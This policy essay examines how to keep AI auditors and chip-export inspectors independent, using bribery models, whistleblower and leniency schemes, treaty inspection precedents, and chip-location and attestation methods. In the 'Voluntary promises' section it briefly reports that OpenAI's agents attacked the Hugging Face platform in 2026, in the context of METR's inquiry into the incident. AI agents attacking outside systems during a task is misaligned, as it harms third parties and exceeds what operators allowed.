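California has started by deciding who may call themselves a qualified auditor. Two bills became law on 9 September 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) record. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state must certify the verification organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding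 who may verify AI* (2026).

The drafts give more detail, but the final laws may differ. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors announced changes in June 2026 to make the bills work together. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a new commission that would write two levels of standard, one for meeting the law and another for going well beyond it. The commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarises a draft from March 2026, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) says that the public would be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and puts the programme's cost at $5 million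 to $10 million a year.

An auditor that can be removed from the register has something to lose. In the example above, leniency was profitable unless discovery would cost the auditor more than $15 million, and a firm that could no longer audit anyone might lose that much. But Gujarat could also remove auditors, and they still filed false reports, presumably because the regulator seldom had proof. Registration therefore needs to be combined with back-checks. Developers can also still shop among the registered firms, because registration does not assign auditors to clients or set their fees.

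The two states' approaches would work better together. Illinois could require developers to use an auditor whose name a state agency draws from an official register.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could replace the auditor without breaking the law.

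Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator who is there every week can see whether safety tests take place between audits, which a yearly visitor can't. But the evaluator will also get to know the staff and may come to share their outlook, which is one route to capture. The protection would be stronger if an outside body employed the evaluators, moved them between companies and received their findings directly.

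Even a well-meant arrangement can leave an evaluator dependent on the company. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web reports that OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for the inquiry, worth about $400,000. METR worked with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. An investigator who needs such help may hesitate to offend the company that gives it. The free access itself is a weaker motive for leniency, because METR used it for the inquiry and did not profit from it. An independent fund could pay for the computing instead, but only the company can grant access to an unreleased model.

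| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord and embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Yearly audit compulsory from January 2028 | Law; verifiers certified by January 2028 | None |
| Who selects | Developer | Registration assigns nobody | Company, unless it agrees otherwise |
| Who pays | Developer; fee may not depend on result | Registration sets no fee | Company, unless it agrees otherwise |
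| Who accredits | No state licence in LegiScan's summary; auditor must be competent | State | No binding rule |
| Rotation | No limit in LegiScan's summary | Registration alone requires none | No binding rule |
| Sanction on a bad auditor | No licence to lose, on LegiScan's summary | Suspension or removal, in an earlier draft | No binding rule |
| Access | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | Depends on the audit | Whatever the company allows |
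| Who sees the report | Developer and state officials; public gets a summary and redacted report | Depends on the law that requires the audit | No binding rule |

### Are there enough competent auditors?

Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to judge the safety of a frontier model. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". She argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register of them would encourage inconsistent or doubtful audits.

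The way clients hire may cause part of the shortage of auditors. In Gujarat, good auditors had left a market that rewarded cheap, favourable reports, and when the researchers offered a fee that covered honest work, more firms applied than they needed. A guaranteed fee might likewise persuade AI specialists to set up audit firms. Developers could afford to fund this. If ten of them each paid $2 million a year into a pool, it would raise $20 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend billions on chips.

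The lack of standards is harder to answer. Gujarat's engineers could measure the same chimney again and get a comparable number. A second auditor could also recount an AI developer's training compute from the same logs and cloud bills. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer tested a model carefully enough. Accuracy pay would then reward auditors for guessing what the back-checker will think. It makes sense to start with assigned audits and accuracy pay for facts such as compute totals, test dates and security settings, and to pay a flat fee for judgements.

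Random back-checks could also miss an auditor that does few audits. A Gujarat audit team with 15 factories made 45 visits a year, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, so it was almost certain to face at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor with one client and one audit a year would go three years without a back-check about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 51%). The back-checkers should therefore re-examine part of every audit, such as ten randomly chosen statements from each report.

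### Would assigned auditors do worse work?

A developer knows which auditors understand its systems, but an official who picks auditors at random might send one who doesn't. An auditor new to the company may also need months to learn how its computing clusters and safety tests work. Duflo and colleagues accept that this is a problem for complex clients and suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit such clients better.

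A fixed term of three to five years would spread the work of learning the developer's systems over several years and prevent the developer from dismissing the auditor in the meantime. The agency could draw the auditor at random from a shortlist of firms that had passed a technical examination. Developers should be able to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but the agency should decide. If one of five shortlisted firms is lenient, a random draw picks it 20% of the time. Letting the developer first strike out three of the others raises that chance to 50%.

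An auditor whom the developer can't dismiss might also become lazy or extort money. Back-checks expose laziness by showing what the auditor missed. The developer should be able to request a back-check to guard against extortion, and the agency should charge for it only if the original report proves right.

The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring because the same firms did better work when they were assigned. But those firms were taking routine measurements with standard equipment. A badly matched AI auditor could follow every procedure and still not notice that a safety test was meaningless.

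### Keeping the company's secrets

An auditor who sees unredacted documents may learn how a developer trains its models or where its security is weak. A leak could help a competitor or someone who wants to steal the model, so developers will prefer an auditor they have picked and trust.

A developer's secrets can be protected without letting the developer choose the auditor. The auditor can read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and take away only notes that a security officer has checked. The law can punish leaks and bar an auditor's staff from working for a rival for a year or two afterwards. However, such bans make the shortage of experts worse, because many experts will want to work for an AI company later. Large accounting firms protect clients' secrets partly by using separate teams for competing clients, which is easier for a firm with thousands of staff than for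 one with 20.

A developer has good reason to remove security details from the public version of an audit report, but it could also use security as an excuse to remove an embarrassing finding. The auditor should therefore send the complete report directly to the regulator at the same time as to the developer, as Gujarat's auditors did. If the developer blacks out a passage before publication, an official who has read the original can ask why.

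## Inspectors who check one another

Even when an official picks an auditor by lottery, a smuggler with enough money may be able to bribe that one person or firm. If a second inspector reports separately, the smuggler has to bribe both, and either might reveal the scheme. The second inspector helps less if both are likely to fail for the same reason.

### How many inspectors make a bribe unaffordable

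In the earlier data-centre example, an honest report costs the firm $100 million (F), exposure of a bribe costs it a further $50 million (T), and an inspector has $5 million to lose (R + S). Suppose that n inspectors now examine the same site and any one honest report would catch the firm, so it has to bribe them all. If the deal comes to light, which happens with probability Q, everyone in it pays the penalty. In millions of dollars:

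- The inspectors together will accept no less than 5nQ.
- The firm will offer no more than 100 − 150Q.
- A deal is possible only if Q < 100 ÷ (150 + 5n).

If each bribed inspector independently exposes the deal with probability 0.1, perhaps by spending too freely or confiding in a friend, then Q = 1 − 0.9^n.

| Inspectors to bribe | Q | Least they accept together | Most the firm offers | Deal possible? |
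|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 85 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 71.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.34 | 6.9 | 48.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.52 | 18.3 | 21.7 | Yes, barely |
| 8 | 0.57 | 22.8 | 14.6 | No |

Having eight inspectors instead of one makes bribery harder mainly by reducing what the firm will offer. Eight inspectors want $22 million more than one does, while the firm's best offer falls by $70 million because a secret is more likely to get out when eight people know it.

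If the inspectors all fail together, a deal with eight of them is no more likely to be exposed than a deal with one, so Q stays at 0.1. The firm will still pay up to $85 million, and each extra inspector adds only $500,000 to the bribe. It would take more than 170 inspectors to make the bribe unaffordable. Most real teams fall between this case and full independence. If the inspectors come from two agencies, and those within an agency fail together, Q is 0.19 and the firm can still afford a deal until it has to bribe 76 of them.

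These figures also assume that every inspector sees the evidence and files a separate report. If the team leader writes one report for everyone, the firm needs to bribe only the leader. If the inspectors divide the site, the firm needs to bribe only the one who inspects the hall with the missing servers.

### Why inspectors fail together

Inspectors with the same employer have the same boss, who can press them all to be lenient, and colleagues who share a bribe have a reason to protect one another. Sending two BIS officers on an end-use check would therefore be a weaker safeguard than sending one officer and someone from another agency. But inspectors with different employers aren't always independent. Both companies that sent staff to the Keelung site visit stood to profit from the sale.

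A shared source of data can mislead even inspectors who work separately. If a customer forges its inventory, three agencies that each check the site against it will all be satisfied, and their agreement will make the forgery look more trustworthy. It is even harder for inspectors to avoid relying on a single national authority, because it may issue their visas, employ their escorts and control the electricity records.

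Wasil and colleagues compare a mix of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. A shell company with false customs papers and its own bank account could fool both customs analysts and financial investigators.

An agency can measure how often inspectors miss the same faults by planting faults at a test site. Suppose two inspectors visit separately and each misses 20% of them. If they fail independently, both will miss the same fault about 4% of the time. If both miss it 15% of the time, the second inspector adds very little.

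### Late assignment, rotation and back-checks

Suppose 8 of an agency's 40 inspectors are corrupt. A smuggler who can influence the schedule will have two of the eight assigned to the inspection. If the agency draws two names at random, the chance that both are corrupt is 8/40 × 7/39, or about 3.6%. Drawing the names on the day of departure also leaves the smuggler little time to find out who is coming and what bribe they might accept.

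When a lottery assigns inspectors, a smuggler has reason to bribe whoever runs the draw, so the agency should hold it in front of witnesses. The lottery may also offer little protection if few inspectors are qualified. If only three speak the local language and know how to test an AI server, the smuggler can guess who will come.

When inspectors rotate, a firm that has bribed one to overlook missing servers must also bribe the next. If the agency changes the inspector every six months, a firm that hides the same gap for four years has to bribe eight people, the number at which the deal described above collapsed. With yearly rotation it has to bribe only four, and the servers may be obsolete before a fifth arrives. But a new inspector takes time to learn a site, and frequent changes could leave the operator's staff as the only people who know how it works. Staggering the terms of two inspectors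 helps, because one already knows the site when the other arrives.

Back-checks like those in Gujarat make a corrupt deal more likely to be exposed without a large team at every visit. If the back-checker always finds the truth, takes no bribes and repeats a share r of inspections, a deal with one inspector stays secret with probability 0.9 × (1 − r). To raise the probability of exposure above the critical value of 0.645, the agency would have to repeat about 61% of inspections, though it could concentrate the repeat visits on large orders.

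### Inspectors from the other side

An inspector from a rival state usually has less to gain from a favorable report and more to lose by taking a bribe for one, which could amount to treason. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

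A rival government, by contrast, may exaggerate what its inspectors find if it wants an excuse to leave a treaty or wants to damage a competitor's AI industry. Mixed teams can limit this if each side records the same measurements and keeps its own copy. The two sides may still argue about what the measurements mean, but neither can easily change the recorded number of chips.

### Hiding the inspector's incentives

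Even one inspector can be hard to bribe if the smuggler doesn't know how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) shows that an authority can sometimes create this uncertainty by randomly varying inspectors' incentives and telling each inspector only their own.

In the simplest version of the model, a criminal gains an amount g from breaking the rules and loses k if the inspector reports it. An inspector who hides the evidence loses a wage w with probability q, and so accepts any bribe above qw. If everyone knows w, the authority must set it at g ÷ q, so that the bribe equals the criminal's gain from the crime.

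Suppose g is $20,000, k is $40,000 and q is 0.2. With a known wage, each inspector needs a job worth $100,000. Suppose instead that half the inspectors, chosen at random, have a job worth $100,000, and the others have a job they would not mind losing. The criminal then has two options.

- **Offer slightly more than $20,000.** Every inspector accepts, but the bribe costs more than the crime brings in.
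- **Offer almost nothing.** Half the inspectors accept. The other half report the crime, so the expected loss is 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000, which cancels the gain.

Neither option is profitable, and the average job costs the authority $50,000 instead of $100,000. With a range of secret wages instead of two, the average cost falls to about $31,000. The saving is larger when the penalty is large compared with the gain from crime.

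The authority can instead keep wages the same and vary scrutiny. It could secretly tell some inspectors that someone will almost certainly recheck their work, and tell others that a recheck is unlikely. Undercover officers have a similar effect. Ortner and Chassang cite Operation Ampscam, in which New York police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A smuggler who has heard of such an operation has to consider that any inspector who seems open to a bribe may be an undercover officer.

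The scheme has two limits. It fails if inspectors can prove their incentives to the smuggler, for example with a payslip that shows the secret wage. Inspectors also already differ in private ways, such as how guilty they would feel, and depending on how those differences are distributed, randomizing wages can make bribery easier. If few inspectors would accept a small bribe but the number willing to accept rises faster and faster as the offer grows, lowering some wages gains the smuggler more inspectors than raising others loses, so the authority should pay everyone the same.

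An authority can find out whether spreading inspectors' wages further apart would reduce crime, even though fewer reported violations could mean either less crime or more bribery. It needs inspectors on several secret wage levels, assigned to sites at random. Suppose those on high wages report violations at 6% of sites, those on middle wages at 3% and those on low wages at 2%. If a few inspectors were moved from middle wages, half to high and half to low, their average reporting rate would rise from 3% to 4%, assuming smugglers did not change their behaviour. In the model, that means the move would reduce crime. If the middle group reported violations at 5% of sites, the same move would increase crime.

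Secret wages, like ordinary good pay, can stop small bribes, but a smuggler with a large order can outbid them.

### Insiders who report

Inspectors aren't the only people who know about a corrupt deal. Suppose 20 employees know, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 6%, the combined chance rises to 71%, which is above the critical value for bribing a single inspector. Conspirators can respond by telling fewer people. If only five know, each with a 6% chance of reporting, the combined chance is 27%. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers, but a scheme that needs thousands of replica servers can't be very small.

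The leading American proposal is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would set up a whistleblower reward programme at BIS. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 after replacing the original text with an amendment, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, a whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also provide confidentiality and protection from retaliation.

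The whistleblower proposal did not appear to be law by early December 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill after 21 May and shows the House still to vote. Congressional leaders agreed in December to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* does not name the whistleblower proposal among them.

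Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) warns that someone who reports an export violation currently has no automatic right to a reward, anonymity or immunity. A Justice Department pilot accepts tips about export controls and may pay for them, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. In October 2026 the department announced another programme, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to charges, but it covers health-care and benefits fraud, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions*.

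The bill follows the SEC's reward programme, which IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. In a case Wasil and colleagues describe, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. Rewards for reporting chip smuggling may be smaller, because a front company may not be able to pay a large fine as a bank can. A 30% reward would be about $76 million on a $252 million fine like the one Applied Materials paid, but at most $1.5 million if the offender were a front company with only $5 million. Congress could strengthen the incentive by also counting the value of seized servers when calculating the reward.

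PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* says the House version covers people who are not US citizens, which matters because the warehouse workers and local sales staff who see chips being diverted are often abroad. Warner's office says federal employees can't claim rewards for information from their official duties. An export control officer therefore could not collect a reward by inventing a violation, but would also earn nothing extra for turning down a bribe.

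A reward is of little use to an employee who expects to lose a career or face violence. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers a wrongdoer who threatens to punish anyone who probably talked. If an agency searches a site only after a tip, the operator can infer from the search that someone reported it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the authority must weaken the link between the report and its response.

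Random searches can protect insiders who send tips by hiding which searches a tip prompted. If insiders send tips about 2% of sites and the agency searches all of those plus a random 10% of the rest, an operator who is searched can infer only a 17% chance that there was a tip. The drawback is that about five in six searches start without one. Routine interviews also protect insiders, because an employee who reveals something does not stand out if inspectors speak to everyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular conversations between inspectors and staff, partly because a determined employer might block other contact.

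### Leniency for the first to confess

The insiders who know most are usually guilty themselves, so they aren't eligible for a reward for innocent witnesses. Leniency for the first conspirator to confess gives each of them a reason to fear that another will confess first.

Suppose an inspector is one of eight people bribed and has accepted $3 million. If the deal comes to light, the state takes the money back and the inspector loses a further $5 million. The first to confess must return the bribe but loses nothing else. An inspector who stays silent gains an average of 3 − 8p million dollars, where p is the chance that someone else exposes the deal, so confessing is better once p is above 37.5%. If each of the other seven has a 5% chance of confessing, p is 30% and staying silent is still better. At 7% each, p is about 40% and the inspector should confess, which makes the others more nervous.

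An investigation can start this race by raising everyone's estimate of p. Before an investigation begins, leniency may achieve little. In the Keelung case, the two confessions came after the authorities had begun seizing servers and raiding suspects.

Leniency also makes joining a scheme less risky, because participants know they can confess in return for a lighter penalty. The organiser might recruit several inspectors, take most of the profit and then be the first to confess. Prosecutors can exclude organisers from leniency, but too broad an exclusion would leave out the people with the best evidence. The Justice Department's October programme bars anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime and, with some exceptions, compliance staff. A chip programme that copied both rules would exclude the bribed inspector and often the compliance officer who first noticed something wrong.

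### When the inspected party is a state

A state can control several inspectors at once in ways that no company can. Treaties have mostly dealt with this by having states inspect each other or by using inspectors from an international institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, in work that began at a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Inspectors came from an international institution 47.4% of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9% of the time in bilateral ones.

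Two states can easily organise mutual visits, but a hundred states can't all inspect one another. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. Institutional inspectors were eight to nine times as likely as states inspecting one another to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. These figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't measure which type of inspector caught more cheating.

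For a treaty on AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers.

- **A monitoring network** would gather data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any readings that operators volunteer.
- **On-site inspections** would follow from anomalies in those data or from a state's request, with routine visits to the largest facilities.
- **Automatic challenges** would begin when the data on computing power crossed a set trigger, without any state having to make an accusation.

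Governments tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector, so the right to demand one goes unused. The third layer addresses this with an automatic trigger, but governments would then fight over how to set the trigger. The first layer would help with independence only if some of its data came from outside the inspected state, because a government that runs both the power grid and the data centre can falsify both sets of records.

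*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also recommends combining imperfect tools, including cooperative checks and unilateral ones such as satellite images and intelligence. A state can deceive inspectors and hide a building from satellites, but success at one doesn't ensure success at the other.

### The lessons of nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience inspecting states that can reject its inspectors. Under its standard agreement, a state can object to a named inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's governing board, but that process is slow and political. In 2007 Iran barred 38 inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more, who according to the agency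 made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country.

Some right of refusal is probably unavoidable, since a state may have good reason to think an inspector is a spy. But refusals weaken random assignment. If a pool of 100 inspectors includes 20 experts who know how to spot a disguised training run, a state that can refuse 20 inspectors will refuse those experts. A treaty could cap the number of refusals and have the state approve a large pool in advance, so the organisation can draw names from it shortly before each visit.

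The state also controls inspectors' access. Routine nuclear inspections under the standard agreement take place at agreed points within declared facilities, often with a week's notice. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but when it did in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was informative, but the inspectors did not learn from it what was inside the buildings.

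A larger team of inspectors checking the same points would not have uncovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme before 1991. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha complex to check the declared reactor fuel, and found it all in place as late as November 1990. After the Gulf War, a defector's account and American satellite images helped inspectors find equipment that Iraq was moving from place to place. Both sources were outside the system of declared sites, so Iraq could not defeat them through its control of that system.

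### What redundancy costs

Every extra inspector is another person who could leak a secret. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with eight inspectors and 39% with 50. States also have reason to worry about deliberate leaks. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Dividing the secrets between inspectors reduces the risk, but at least two inspectors must still see any fact on which they are meant to check each other.

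More inspectors also cause more false alarms. Suppose each inspector wrongly reports a violation at 5% of honest sites, and any one report shuts down the operator's servers. With eight independent inspectors, about 34% of honest operators would face a shutdown. Requiring two reports would cut this to about 6%, but a smuggler would then need to bribe only seven of the eight inspectors, and a deal with seven was still barely possible. A better rule would let a single report trigger a quick recheck while the servers keep running.

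Inspectors may also work less hard when they know somebody else is checking. One careful inspector who finds 90% of violations does better than two who rely on each other and find 60% each, because the pair find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, and added that managers who trust the extra protection may take more risks. Sealed reports help, because each inspector must commit to a finding before seeing the other's, and a manager can see who missed what.

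Finally, qualified inspectors are scarce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers on frontier AI. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experienced staff because it limits service to seven years. An AI inspectorate that recruited all its experts from the same two or three companies would also lose some of its independence.

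An authority can avoid many of these drawbacks by combining a few different checks instead of sending eight inspectors everywhere. Suppose two inspectors each have a 10% chance of exposing a deal, a back-check has a 30% chance and an insider has a 35% chance. If all four are independent, the deal stays secret with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 37%. The chance of exposure is therefore about 63%, just above the 62.5% at which a deal with two inspectors stops being possible.

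## Replacing the inspector's word with measurement

A smuggler pays an inspector because the inspector decides what goes in the report, and measurement leaves the inspector less to decide. In the Keelung case, a manager could email his company that an inspection was complete, but an email could not have made 74 servers in China send signed replies from a building in Taiwan. People still have to install the instruments, set the limits and judge unusual readings, so measurement moves some of the inspector's discretion to them.

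### Locating a chip by signal delay

A "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known address, can test where a chip is in four steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km a second, the chip can be no farther away than 300,000 × t ÷ 2 km, where t is the round trip in seconds.

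If a server sends a chip a random number and gets the chip's answer back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The operator cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random. The operator can delay the reply to make a nearby chip look distant, but cannot make a distant chip look near. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean only that the network was busy.

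Whether 1,500 km is close enough depends on where the landmark is. The distances below are approximate and in a straight line.

| Landmark | Nearest point of mainland China or Hainan | Round trip that rules out both | Farthest chip that could pass over straight fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 2,700 km | Under 18 ms | 1,800 km |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | Under 13 ms | 1,300 km |
| Bangkok | 800 km | Under 5 ms | 500 km |

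The distances in the last column are shorter because light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Cables also take detours and routers add delays, so an honest operator may need a landmark within a few hundred kilometres.

The test locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself, so if someone copied the key into a small device in Malaysia, the device could answer while the chip ran in China. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip. Megaspeed's known shipments went to Malaysia, a lawful destination, so chips that stayed there would have passed regardless of who used them.

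Avellar points out that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when the alleged smugglers in New York and Keelung moved theirs. The authorities can partly fix this by treating a missing reply as a warning. For example, they could visit any server that has not replied within 30 days of delivery. Avellar suggests a similar order, with delay checks first and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The proposed methods could be in place within about a year.

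### Attestation by a secret key

The signature in step 2 is a form of attestation. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret key and a matching certificate. Anyone with the certificate can check the chip's signature without learning the key. The chip can also sign a measurement of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, so a verifier can tell whether anyone has altered the firmware.

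Nvidia already offers this in a product called Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia explained in May 2026, the operator installs a small software agent on each server. The agent collects measurements that the chip has signed and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

A pass shows that a genuine chip with approved firmware replied, so a dummy server would fail however convincing its labels were. But it doesn't show whether the chip is training a model or serving customers, or whether undeclared chips are in the next room. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence also works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and the H200s that the United States has licensed for China.

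### Nvidia's software requirement and the Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary maintenance tool. When Nvidia first described it, the company said its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia had argued in August 2025 that a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). That is a serious objection to kill switches but a weak one to location checks, which only need the chip to sign a number.

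Nvidia changed its position during the Megaspeed affair. In mid-November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that partners had to join Fleet Intelligence to keep their official status. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive whose company has a hub in Malaysia. He said he would adopt the software if it helped his customers get approved, but worried that honest buyers faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

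The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about a ninth of the number the administration licensed for Chinese companies in roughly six months. The requirement may also miss the buyers who matter most. Flying Tiger was a server trader, and the front company in the Super Micro case said it was buying for its own use, so it isn't clear that either would count as a neocloud.

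It is also unclear how well the location check works. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delay along with data from the servers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* calls the location approximate. Nvidia's technical description in May explained the attestation but not the location method, so outsiders can't tell how close the landmarks are or what happens after a slow reply. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

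The Chip Security Act would turn a company's policy into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, his version gave companies six months from enactment to add location verification to controlled chips and required exporters to report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

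Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If a sworn statement is enough, as an earlier account of the bill suggested, the government will again be relying on someone's word. The Commerce Department would have to decide which methods count. An industry group that includes Nvidia has called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

### Seals, cameras and meters

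Nuclear inspectors have used tamper-evident seals and cameras for decades, but using them on AI servers under a treaty is only a proposal. A genuine, intact seal shows that nobody has opened a cabinet since an inspector closed it, but not what was inside at the time or what the servers have since done over their network cables.

Data centre operators also have honest reasons to break seals. In 2024, Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty chips or their connections during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 H100s would have about five interruptions a day. Not every fault requires opening a server, but an inspector who had to approve each repair would soon approve them out of habit.

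A camera can show that nobody carried servers out of a room, as long as it covers every exit and the footage is real. Avellar warns that remote video is easier to stage than a visit, for example with AI-generated footage. An inspector can make staging harder by directing a live walk-through and making requests the operator could not have predicted.

Electricity meters limit how much computing an operator can hide. An operator that claims a thousand eight-chip servers are idle, for example, can't explain a reading of 10 megawatts. The operator can waste power to look busier, but to look less busy it must tamper with the meter or find another supply, such as its own generators. An inspector can learn little about the type of work from the total. More detailed readings can help. Researchers have demonstrated an AI-based inspector that used power, memory use, temperature and other data to distinguish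 training from everyday use, but the demonstration doesn't establish that it would work against an operator trying to fool it.

Network taps copy the traffic in a cable and can reveal more. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. One deployment for the Frankfurt exchange used 60 devices to capture and time-stamp trading traffic. But AI traffic contains customers' data and trade secrets, which no company would willingly let a rival government read. If the traffic is encrypted, an inspector may learn only that data moved.

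### A design for rivals who trust neither side's chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a plan for using network taps without exposing those secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers two rival states, each of which may be colluding with all of its own companies. The plan is meant to check individual jobs, because a treaty might ban certain uses of an approved model, and a total for training compute would not reveal those uses.

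The system works as follows.

1. Network taps at the edge of a group of servers calculate a "hash", a short fingerprint, of all the traffic that crosses. The fingerprint does not disclose the traffic, but any change to the traffic would change the fingerprint.
2. Both sides receive the same fingerprints. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifying state picks some of the fingerprints at random. The operator must feed the matching traffic into an isolated room in its own data centre.
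4. In that room, separate computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party repeat the computation and check it against the rules.
5. The computers must all agree before any result leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

Using one computer that both states trusted would be simpler, but Cankaya thinks nobody can build one soon. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One difficulty is that a factory can sabotage a chip by slightly altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

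In MIRI's design, each side therefore trusts only its own computer. The parts that both must trust, such as one-way links and glass splitters that copy a light signal into two fibres, do no computing. Inspectors from either side can take these apart and examine them. The operator might still fear that the verifier's computer will leak secrets through tiny changes in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the operator's equipment resends each message at a random moment, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the message is unchanged.

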